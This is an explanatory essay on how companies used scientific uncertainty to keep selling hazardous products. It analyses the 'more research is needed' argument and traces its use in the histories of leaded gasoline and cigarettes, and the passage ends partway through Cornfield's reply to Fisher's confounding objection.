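# Scientific uncertainty as a corporate justification for continuing known hazards

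## What is a company claiming when it says more research is needed?

When a product is suspected of causing harm, its maker can deny the harm, change the product or withdraw it. Companies have often instead used the more-research defence, the argument that an activity may continue without restriction because nobody has yet proved it harmful and the question needs further study. Makers of leaded gasoline, cigarettes and asbestos products used this defence for much of the 20th century, and oil companies, including Exxon, used it over climate change.

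The best-known example is the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement that American tobacco companies and trade associations ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. The sponsors were setting up the committee and used the advertisement to announce it. Experiments on mice had just given wide publicity to the idea that smoking is linked with lung cancer. The sponsors granted that the experimenters were doctors of professional standing, but said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which was at work, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They added that the statistics against smoking could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life. They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health", and they promised to pay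 for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity".

The sponsors did not mention restricting cigarettes or explain why sales should continue while the committee did its work, so readers had to infer the reason.

Robert Kehoe, a physician who worked for the leaded-gasoline industry, called the fuel's possible health hazards well worth investigating but "hypothetical in character". The Oxford Lead Symposium lists his remark among the common replies to critics of leaded gasoline.

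### The argument in premises

With the missing parts written in, the defence runs like this:

1. Nobody has proved that the product causes harm.
2. Nobody should restrict a product until someone has proved that it causes harm.
3. Further research will settle the question.
4. Therefore the company may go on selling the product in the meantime.

Premise 1, that the harm has not been proved, describes the state of the science and can be true. Premise 2, that no action is needed until the harm is proved, is a rule about what to do, which laboratory results can neither support nor refute. The conclusion depends on both. A landlord who smells gas on the stairs has no proof of a leak but clears the building anyway, because half an hour on the pavement is a small inconvenience compared with an explosion. The landlord accepts premise 1 and rejects premise 2. So a company can be honest about the evidence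 and still make a bad argument, and a critic who argues only that the harm has been proved has already conceded premise 2.

Speakers sometimes say outright that action should wait for stronger evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from older disputes. In 1965, during the debate on tobacco, a cancer doctor told the US Congress, "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Both asked for less than proof, and a body of research could provide "reasonably positive evidence".

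Research can never provide proof in the literal sense. Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, start from the premise that science can falsify a claim but cannot prove one, since most findings are probabilistic and ambiguous. If an agency may not regulate until the evidence is unambiguous, opponents can defeat or postpone most regulations, often for decades. The paper's survey of known controversies was exploratory and cannot show how often companies deliberately demand certainty to block regulation, but the logical point does not depend on the survey.

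The conclusion doesn't depend on premise 3, which only makes the wait look short. To expect a short wait, we would need a study that could answer the question, someone willing to run it, and a result the company would accept. Companies that use this defence usually name none of these. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies of hazards and the official response to them, reports that after leaded gasoline came on the market, several decades passed with virtually no independent research into its effects.

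The four lines also leave out who bears the risk during the wait. While the committee deliberates, the company keeps earning revenue and its customers, workers or neighbours remain exposed. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* (Phillips and Goodman, 2004) points out that keeping the status quo is also a decision. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt, 2012), a history of tobacco industry tactics, adds that claims of uncertainty and lack of proof lead to the claim that individuals are responsible for the risk. By that reasoning, a smoker who hears that the question is open and lights up has made a personal choice.

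Still, premise 2 is partly right. Every product is under suspicion from somebody, and restrictions leave people with less money, less convenience and sometimes worse health. Bradford Hill, the British statistician whose 1965 lecture Phillips and Goodman discuss, wanted the required evidence to vary with the consequences of being wrong. Slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might justify replacing a suspect oil in a workplace. Hill asked for very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a household fuel they liked. On that view, premise 2 is roughly right in some cases and badly wrong in others, so a company that relies on it should explain why it holds in its own case.

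### Terms the dispute turns on

A *hazard* is something able to cause harm, and *risk* is how likely and how severe that harm is at a given exposure. Asbestos board sealed inside a wall is a hazard, but the risk to people in the room stays small until someone drills into it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, calls this distinction fundamental in the preamble to *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025). IARC's working groups judge only whether an agent can cause cancer. They identify a hazard even where the risk looks low, because low exposures may be widespread and nobody has measured exposure in many populations. The claims "it causes cancer" and "it is safe as people normally use it" can therefore both be true.

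Two questions about proof are easily confused. The *burden of proof* determines whether the maker or the critic must supply the evidence. A drug company has to show regulators that a new medicine is safe before selling it, whereas in 1954 critics of cigarettes had to show harm. The *standard of proof* determines how strong the evidence must be. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a health-based limit on lead in gasoline in 1972, it read the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. That was a decision about the standard of proof. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of full certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection, also starts with the standard, though some versions shift the burden too.

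Anyone who decides on incomplete evidence risks two kinds of error, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. A *false positive* is treating something harmless as harmful, as US regulators did with the sweetener saccharin. A *false negative* is treating something harmful as harmless, as they did with leaded gasoline. Critics of precaution warn that it produces many false positives, so the European Environment Agency had two researchers review 88 alleged cases. They confirmed only four: saccharin, food irradiation, a blight of American corn, and the US response to swine flu in 1976, which itself caused some deaths. Most of the others turned out to be real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or trades of one risk for another. The count casts doubt on the usual lists of overreaction, but it does not give a rate of false positives, because nobody knows how many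 needless precautions drew no complaints.

In epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, *relative risk* is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. If 20 in 1,000 smokers and 2 in 1,000 non-smokers develop a disease, the relative risk is 10. A small relative risk can still mean many extra cases. If a disease affects 1 in 100 unexposed people and an exposure raises that rate by a tenth, the relative risk is only 1.1, but the exposure causes 100,000 extra cases among 100 million exposed people.

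A *confounder* is a third factor that could produce a link between an exposure and a disease without the exposure causing the disease. For example, coffee drinkers might have more lung cancer only because more of them smoke. The tobacco companies reasonably suggested confounding when they referred to "other aspects of modern life". That explanation becomes less plausible as the relative risk grows because, as IARC notes, a confounder is less likely to produce a strong association.

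*Latency* is the time between first exposure and the appearance of disease; a worker who starts breathing asbestos dust at 20 may fall ill at 50. IARC says the latency of cancer is sometimes more than 20 years, and concludes that follow-up much shorter than about 30 years cannot show that an agent is harmless. Latency seriously weakens premise 3. If a product goes on sale in 1950 and causes a disease with a latency of 25 years, the first cases appear around 1975. Even if sales stop then, new cases will keep appearing until about 1999, when people first exposed in 1974 fall ill.

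### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Studies of people carry the most weight. After 29 months of following 21,296 doctors who smoked and 3,093 who did not, the British researchers Richard Doll and Bradford Hill reported in 1954 that lung cancer and mortality rose with the number of cigarettes smoked (*Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*). Such a study observes people who chose their own habits, so chance, confounders and errors in measuring exposure could still distort the result. Randomly assigning people to smoke or abstain would remove most of these doubts, but it would be unethical, and practically impossible when the disease takes a long time to appear (*Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*). A company that insists on experimental proof in humans is therefore asking for a study that cannot ethically be done. Burdorf (2024) observes in *When will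 we have enough evidence to require improvements at the workplace?* that asbestos would never have been banned under that standard.

Researchers can run the experiment on animals. IARC reports that most known human carcinogens that have been adequately tested in animals cause cancer in at least one species, and for some of them the animal results came first. It is less certain that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in people. The chemical may act through a process that exists in rats and not in people, tumours may occur in different organs, and the laboratory dose may be far from the ordinary one. The lack of a positive animal result does not show that a product is safe, either. IARC says the older demand that scientists reproduce a cancer in animals before accepting its cause later became a hurdle to recognising tobacco smoke as a hazard.

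Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent acts inside the body. The Environmental Protection Agency relied on it in its 1972 proposal. Lead disrupts the production of heme, a component of blood, and the agency took this as an early step towards the nerve damage that doctors already knew from higher doses. Mechanistic evidence can come years before anyone counts cases of disease. For many chemicals it is most of the evidence available, because long human studies and lifetime animal tests cover only a fraction of the chemicals people are exposed to. It does not show whether the early change leads to disease, or in how many people.

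The last type is the forecast, a judgement about harm made before there are victims to count. In April 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning from gasoline would develop so insidiously that leaded fuel would be in nearly universal use "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) reports that use was nearly universal by 1950. Henderson could not have measured the harm, because no instrument before the 1940s could detect lead in small enough quantities. A forecast leaves open how large the harm will be, when it will occur, and whether it will occur at all. Forecasts also seem more reliable in hindsight than they are, because people remember Henderson and forget the warnings that proved wrong.

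### Three senses of a "known" hazard

"They knew" is the usual accusation against these companies, and it can mean three things.

A hazard can be "known" in the sense that the harm has been publicly established. The American Cancer Society and the medical authorities of several countries recognised in 1954 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General's report followed in 1964. Once a harm is public knowledge, a company's claim that it is still uncertain is false, and the defence fails even if uncertainty would justify waiting for more research.

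A company that says more research is needed may privately hold strong evidence of harm. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that documents made public through whistleblowers and lawsuits showed that tobacco companies knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine was addictive, and hid it. Such a company may be able to say truthfully that the published science contains no proof, partly because it has not published its own results.

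A company may also say more research is needed when no data yet show the harm but a competent person could foresee it. In the 1920s, a cluster of workers handling tetraethyl lead, the gasoline additive, fell ill at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* records that four in five of them had convulsions, five died, and production resumed after a brief pause. The deaths did not show how traces of lead in street air would affect children, but they were a good reason to find out before selling the fuel everywhere.

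Concealing evidence is a more serious accusation than ignoring a foreseeable harm, because the first is a form of deceit and the second is closer to negligence. The accusations also require different documents. Published reviews can show when a hazard became publicly known, but only a company's own files can show what it knew privately. Showing that a harm was foreseeable requires a warning from before the product came into wide use.

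In the table below, a "first serious warning" is a credible suspicion on record, which can come long before confirmation. For cigarettes the gap was about four decades, from the physician Isaac Adler's 1912 monograph to the studies of the 1950s. The last column does not fit premise 3 well. American cars began to switch to unleaded fuel in 1975 because lead ruined catalytic converters, which clean exhaust. The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman's evidence linking lead with poorer learning in schoolchildren did not appear until 1979. Leaded petrol for cars was sold until July 2021, when Algerian service stations stopped selling it, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

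| Case | First serious warning | Public position | What ended or limited the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | Refinery poisonings in the 1920s; Henderson's forecast, 1925 | The hazards are worth studying but "hypothetical" | Catalytic converters from 1975; rapid US phasedown from 1986; worldwide end in 2021 |
| Cigarettes | Adler's monograph, 1912 | There is "no proof" that smoking causes lung cancer | Still on sale; health warnings, taxes and smoking bans after the 1964 Surgeon General's report |
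| Asbestos | British factory inspectors' report, 1898 | In the 1980s and 1990s: chrysotile, the most widely used type, is safe | National bans; a ban across the European Union from 2005 |
| Exxon and climate change | US presidential science advisers, 1965; a briefing by Exxon's own scientist, 1977 | Climate science is "unsettled" (newspaper advertisement, 2000) | Fossil fuel use continues, under climate policies that vary by country |

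## How did makers of leaded gasoline put the burden of proof on their critics?

General Motors wanted engines with higher compression, which get more work out of each gallon, but ordinary gasoline burned too fast in them and made a damaging knock. In 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at the company found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in each gallon stopped the knock. The dose cost about a penny (Kovarik 2005, *Ethyl*). Leaded gasoline went on sale in parts of the United States on 1 February 1923. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and they kept the word "lead" off the label.

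Nobody had tested how exhaust from leaded gasoline would affect people. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, traces the first official warning to October 1922, when the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. A director there advised against a government study, which might take a year, and suggested relying on industry for data. That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that the company had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably hold too little lead to detect. Within three years, his colleagues were demanding that anyone who disagreed provide data.

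General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust. By August 1924 the contract let Ethyl approve any paper before the Bureau published it. The Bureau announced favourable results that autumn, the day after the last of the five Bayway workers died. Men had also died at plants in Deepwater, New Jersey, and Dayton, Ohio. Counts of the dead at the three plants range from 11, given by a labour campaigner in 1925, to 19, in Kovarik's totals. Midgley blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the fluid in front of reporters, although he had recently taken a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

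### What physicians knew in 1925

By then nobody could seriously dispute that lead was a hazard. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, cite a physician in Nero's army and an Australian doctor who in 1892 linked flaking house paint to lead poisoning in ten children. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American authority on industrial lead poisoning, had found more than 500 cases in Illinois. Cumming himself pointed out in his letter to DuPont that lead builds up in the body and that people often fall ill from minute daily amounts.

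Nobody knew how much lead from exhaust would collect in city air once most cars burned leaded gasoline, how much of it people would absorb, or what small amounts would do to them over decades. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who was studying the additive for Ethyl, wrote privately in May 1925 that the more he worked with it, the less sure he was whether it endangered the public. He was convinced there was "some hazard" and wanted unprejudiced people to study its extent. His uncertainty seems honest, though he asked his correspondent to keep it confidential.

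The companies also knew of other ways to stop engine knock, but they presented lead as the only one. In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. Yet Needleman and Gee record that in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol and praised the fuel there. Kovarik cites a US Commerce Department report from May 1925 that found alcohol blends in routine use in two dozen other countries. Midgley put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, so the companies could have defended lead as the cheapest option.

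### The conference of 20 May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May, and two weeks later Cumming brought companies, scientists, officials and unions together in Washington. He opened by saying that no federal law let his agency control interstate shipments of the additive, even if it proved injurious. According to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he added that assurances he had received made him certain compulsion would be unnecessary. States and cities could still ban the fuel, but at the federal level the public would have to rely on the companies' assurances.

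Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, publicly promised that if anyone showed an actual danger, "the distribution of gasoline with lead in it will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, opinion alone was no reason to discard something so useful. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an apparent "gift of God" and said that only "proofs of the fact" should stop its use.

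Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the companies to carry the burden of proof. In a letter to the Bureau of Mines, he complained that authorities had never prohibited anything until it had killed a number of people. He hoped that in future a company would have to prove such a substance harmless before putting it into general use. Hamilton doubted that any precaution would work outside a plant, because nobody could supervise the whole country the way a factory could supervise its workers. She urged the companies to drop lead and look for something else. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, thought the day's evidence already showed a hazard, and that only long and careful study could justify continuing.

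Most of the public health experts nevertheless sided with Kehoe on the burden of proof. Industry had told them that oil was running short, and it seemed unfair to ban a fuel that was expected to save oil on suspicion alone. Emery Hayhurst was an Ohio health official and also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which few people knew. He argued that 27 months of sales should have produced some poisonings if the fuel was dangerous. This was a serious point, because drivers had bought about 300 million gallons. But it covered only illness that a doctor would recognise and trace to gasoline, and the physician who treated 39 Bayway workers had found lead in the stools of some who had no symptoms.

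### A seven-month inquiry

The conference asked for a committee of seven scientists and a publicly funded study. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes the study. Physicians examined 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of the drivers, 36 used ordinary gasoline and 77 used leaded. Of the garage and filling-station workers, 21 handled ordinary gasoline and 57 handled leaded. The other 61 men worked in two plants with a known lead-dust problem, and were included to check that the tests could detect poisoning. With few exceptions, the examiners did not know which group a man belonged to. They looked for symptoms, measured lead in faeces and counted stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

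The examiners found 14 cases of lead poisoning among the men from the two dusty plants, which showed that the tests could detect it. Drivers who used leaded gasoline showed no more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled leaded gasoline had absorbed somewhat more than those who did not, but none had recognisable poisoning. In January 1926 the committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations governed the fuel's distribution and use.

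The study was careful, but it addressed a narrow question. Its subjects were all adult men, and their median exposure was about two years. Leaded gasoline had never exceeded 5 per cent of sales in either city, so the study could not show what would happen when nearly every car burned it. Comparing the drivers also revealed little about street air, because both groups drove through the same city.

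One member, Reid Hunt, tentatively estimated the public's exposure at about 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Kovarik traces this figure to a test at Ethyl's laboratory, which suggested that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine, but an engine retains lead like that only early in its running. By the 1960s city air held more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, at least fifty times Hunt's estimate, though far more cars were burning the fuel by then.

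The committee knew its study was limited and warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease even from the slight storage of lead it had observed. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the research, but the Public Health Service never ran the follow-up. Kehoe explained in 1928 that because the first study had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further work, under the Service's supervision. He carried out that work for Ethyl and reported no evidence of a hazard.

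### The Kehoe paradigm

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that the position Kehoe took at the conference held off controls for nearly four decades. That position began with a demand for data on actual harm, but Kehoe never specified what data would be enough. Critics therefore had to prove harm, and the companies could decide whether the proof was sufficient.

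The next step is to treat the absence of such data as evidence of safety. Newspapers widely reported that the 1926 committee had called the fuel safe, though it had not. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop disparaging Ethyl gasoline, on the ground that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. By then the government had let ten years pass without the follow-up study its committee had wanted.

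Kehoe's promise to stop made waiting for proof seem harmless. It also committed the companies to little, because no one could enforce it. Nriagu draws on the historian Alan Loeb, who pointed out that the companies would do well whatever the science showed, since even a harmful fuel would stay on sale for the many years it took to prove the harm.

Finally, the makers of leaded gasoline controlled the research that could show harm. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors put up $130,000 to start the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, with Kehoe as director. He was also Ethyl's medical director, and the lead industry paid his salary, apart from a dollar a year from the university. In 1966 he told a Senate committee that his laboratory had done most of the work on lead in the general population. Critics who had to show harm therefore depended largely on evidence from the industry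 that stood to lose if they did.

J. F. Cole, an industry defender, was still making the argument in 1975. He conceded that scientists did not know lead's effects where they lacked the means to measure them, but called this ignorance "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions". He also objected, fairly, that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe. A rule like Henderson's, read strictly, would therefore keep almost everything off the market. Edsall's demand for careful and prolonged study before sales continued avoids this problem, because a company can meet it.

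Nriagu thinks the industry paid for research mainly to create uncertainty. The Bureau of Mines contract shows that the companies wanted control over results, but not what Kehoe believed. He spoke with complete confidence for forty years and may just have been wrong, and few people could risk correcting him.

### Patterson and "natural" lead

Kehoe based his scientific case on the claim that lead in the body was natural. He argued that people had always absorbed it from food and water, that their bodies excreted about as much as they took in, and that it did no harm below a threshold. He had volunteers eat or breathe lead for months or years, and put the threshold for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He said the public was far below that level.

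Kehoe's evidence that lead in the body was natural came from comparison groups that had themselves been exposed to lead. He first compared Dayton workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who did not, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers cooked in and ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes himself.

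Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the problem by accident while measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and his chemicals kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water. There he could measure amounts of lead that contamination had hidden from other researchers. In a 1965 paper he estimated that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount of lead, and argued that the levels Kehoe called "normal" were typical but far above natural. He estimated that preindustrial air contained 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, about a two-thousandth of the level in cities.

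The journal had asked Kehoe to review Patterson's paper. He called Patterson woefully ignorant of the field but recommended publication so that readers could see his faults. Patterson later said that Ethyl representatives offered him research money for favourable results, and that after he refused he lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

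Patterson's measurements showed that lead could not be assumed natural, and therefore harmless, just because everyone had it in their bodies. He suspected that typical levels made people ill but had no medical data to prove it. That evidence came in the 1970s from publicly funded studies of children, including Needleman's.

### The damage and the phase-out

When the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut lead on health grounds in 1973, Ethyl and DuPont did not honor Kehoe's promise. They sued, arguing among other things that lead in the air had poisoned nobody, and finally lost in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). By the early 1970s, leaded gasoline used more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in the United States, and Nriagu puts the American total for 1926 to 1985 at over 6 million tons.

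Blood lead levels fell quickly once refiners used less lead. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American gasoline fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. Children averaged 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 and 3.6 by the late 1990s, according to Needleman. Some of the fall may have come from other measures, such as the 1971 ban on indoor lead paint. Researchers have since linked levels of 5 micrograms and below to damage in children. The average child in 1978 had about three times that much but was still far below Kehoe's threshold.

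Needleman's study of children's teeth found a difference of about five IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small. On a standard IQ curve (mean 100, standard deviation 15), a five-point drop across a whole population raises the share of people below 70 from about 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to about 1 per cent.

Sales of leaded gasoline for cars ended worldwide in 2021, 96 years after Kehoe's promise. UNEP then cited an estimate that the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That estimate comes from modeling and is much less certain than the blood measurements.

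## How did tobacco companies prolong doubt about smoking and cancer?

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking with lung cancer in 1939, but the evidence that alarmed cigarette companies began to appear in 1950. That year the medical student Ernst Wynder and the surgeon Evarts Graham reported on 605 American men with lung cancer. Of these, 96.5 per cent had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, against 73.7 per cent of male hospital patients without cancer. In Britain, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male patients of similar age who had other illnesses.

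Both were case-control studies, which start from the disease and look back at what people were exposed to. Only 2 of Doll and Hill's lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the comparison patients. The odds of being a smoker were 647 to 2 among the cancer patients and 622 to 27 among the comparison patients, a ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk. Interviewers who knew the diagnosis might have pressed cancer patients harder about their smoking. Doll and Hill could check for this because doctors had wrongly suspected lung cancer in some of the patients at the time of the interview. Those patients turned out to have smoked about as much as the comparison group.

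In 1953 Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke on the shaved backs of mice. Skin cancers developed in 44 per cent of these mice and in none of the mice that received only the solvent. The experiment showed that smoke contained something able to cause cancer, but it could not show what inhaled smoke does to a human lung.

### The Plaza Hotel meeting

In mid-December 1953 Paul Hahn, president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of rival companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations adviser John W. Hill, who persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. His firm wanted the word "research" in the name of their new committee because it would lend weight to the committee's statements. Someone at the firm wrote that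 the only problem was "confidence, and how to establish it", and worried that smokers would feel guilty fear whenever they lit a cigarette.

The *Frank Statement* followed within three weeks and reached an estimated 43 million people, more than a quarter of the US population. Some of the authorities it relied on for its claim of "no proof" had conceded that the case against smoking might have merit. The public was already divided. In a Gallup poll that January, 41 per cent of Americans said that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

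Some executives may have believed what they signed. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, said many officials in 1953 expected the charges to prove false. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, promised in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it had any thought that it was selling something harmful. Robert Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline in 1925.

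Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers in 1953. He concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer, and that tobacco probably contained carcinogens, although the animal tests were inconclusive. Teague did not claim proof, but his review was far less reassuring than the advertisement his employer helped pay for.

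### The research committee and the lawyers

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee appointed Clarence Cook Little as its scientific director. Little was a geneticist who had run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. The companies chose the scientific board that awarded the grants, and no original member was known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease. In 1957 Little wrote that the industry would support research until "direct experimental evidence" proved or disproved the charges.

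Little's testimony in a 1960 lawsuit shows why the experimental proof he was asking for was unlikely to come. He said the committee had run no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved smoke to be carcinogenic. He had refused to conduct animal experiments, because he thought their results applied only to animals. The committee did not sponsor epidemiology either. Since nobody could ethically assign people to smoke, Little had ruled out every experiment that might have supplied the proof.

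The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, funded real science, much of it on the basic biology of cancer and heart disease. But in a 1989 survey of scientists it had funded, only about one in six said their work was related to understanding smoking and health. The great majority of those surveyed believed that smoking caused serious disease. The industry influenced this research from the start through the choice of questions, though industry money can also influence what a study finds.

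Company lawyers controlled a separate stream of money and chose the "special projects" it funded. The council paid for these projects without the scientific board's usual review, and they could supply evidence and expert witnesses for lawsuits and hearings. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined internal papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco, and concluded that scientific merit played little role in selecting outside projects, although the companies had told the public otherwise.

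The same papers show lawyers steering scientists away from some lines of research. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) argues that a company that sincerely doubted the link between smoking and cancer would not fear that new research might help its opponents. This doesn't quite follow, because a company that honestly thinks its product harmless may still worry that a jury will misread an ambiguous result. Even then, avoiding the research would contradict the promise that the president of Philip Morris made in 1966 to leave no research question unanswered.

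### What the companies wrote and what they said

On 15 November 1961, Philip Morris's research director, Helmut Wakeham, sent the company's research committee a memo reporting that his laboratory had confirmed at least trace amounts of 42 carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to *Ashes to Ashes*, Kluger's history of the American cigarette. Wakeham proposed a programme to develop a "medically acceptable" cigarette, and thought that reducing the carcinogens would take seven to ten years. Nearly every class of compound in smoke contained carcinogens, and many of the flavours came from the same classes.

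When the memo came out in a lawsuit in the 1980s, the company's lawyers answered that nothing in it showed Wakeham believed these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people, and that it was no secret that smoke contained minute amounts of them. Kluger asks why, in that case, Wakeham wanted a major research programme to remove them. The lawyers had a point, since finding a carcinogen in smoke establishes a hazard but not how large the risk is at the dose a smoker gets. But the memo is hard to reconcile with what a Philip Morris official reportedly told *Business Week* in 1963, that if anyone identified a cancer-causing element in smoke, the company could remove it "by the day after".

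The company tried to make cigarettes less risky. In the early 1960s it introduced two brands with more elaborate filters, but both sold poorly. It would not say publicly that the filters were meant to protect health. Kluger explains that industry lawyers feared that claiming less tar was safer would concede that more tar was more harmful, and so expose the companies to lawsuits.

In the table below, each internal record stands beside a public statement from the same organisation.

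| Organisation | Internal record | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 1961: smoke contains 42 identified carcinogens | 1976: nobody has ever identified a hazardous ingredient in smoke |
| R.J. Reynolds | 1962: the evidence against smoking is "overwhelming" and the contrary evidence "scant" | 1963: medical science has been unable to establish a direct causal link with any human disease |
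| Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body | 1972: for nearly twenty years the strategy has been to create doubt | 1978: smoking may be hazardous, "and then it may not be" |

Alan Rodgman, a chemist who later became the company's research director, wrote the Reynolds assessment. In the same 1962 report, he wrote that the company had left much of its data on smoke unpublished because the data concerned carcinogenic compounds or patentable material. In 1955, Little had assured the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow that the industry would immediately disclose any cancer-causing agent that research found in cigarettes.

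In a 1969 memo, a Brown & Williamson executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". He described doubt as the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and as a way to establish a controversy. He expected the controversy to give the company a chance to put across what he called the real facts about smoking. He may therefore have believed the industry was right, but he planned to create doubt before presenting those facts.

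From 1962, Philip Morris also gave $25,000 a year for three years to the Sloan-Kettering Institute, a cancer research centre where Wynder, one of the company's critics, worked by then. In 1964 James Bowling, the executive who handled the company's public relations, told colleagues that the institute had begun to screen Wynder more rigorously before letting him speak in its name, and called the effect "pleasing". Bowling was arguing for more grants when he wrote this, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

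In a 1970 study sponsored by Reynolds, 68 per cent of smokers still either agreed that smoking in moderation is safe or said they did not know. It is impossible to say how much company statements contributed to this, since smokers had their own reasons to hope that moderate smoking was safe.

### Fisher's objection

The best scientific argument on the companies' side came from R. A. Fisher, the British statistician and geneticist who had shown why experimenters should assign treatments at random. He smoked a pipe and advised the British tobacco manufacturers, but neither fact affects whether his argument was sound. In 1957 and 1958 he pointed out that people choose whether to smoke. If some inherited trait made people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, smokers would have more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless. The trait would be a confounder, and quitting would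 not lower anyone's risk of the disease.

Fisher had some evidence that heredity affects smoking. In a set of German twins, about a quarter of the identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with about half of the fraternal pairs. He also noted that lung cancer patients in Doll and Hill's first study reported inhaling slightly less often than the comparison patients, which would be odd if smoke caused the cancer. Later studies, however, found more lung cancer among smokers who inhaled.

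The American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Wynder, replied in 1959. They asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the relative risk researchers had observed in cigarette smokers, which was about nine.

Suppose that smoking does nothing and the hidden factor does everything. People without the factor develop lung cancer at a rate *b*, and having the factor adds an extra *d* to that rate. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the factor and *q* the share of non-smokers who have it. Then:

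- rate among smokers = *b* + *pd*
- rate among non-smokers = *b* + *qd*

The relative risk is the first rate divided by the second. If *b* is zero, so that nobody develops the disease without the factor, the relative risk is *pd*/*qd*, which equals *p*/*q*. If *b* is above zero, it adds the same amount to both rates and moves their ratio closer to 1, so the relative risk can never be larger than *p*/*q*. A factor can fully account for a relative risk of nine only if it is at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

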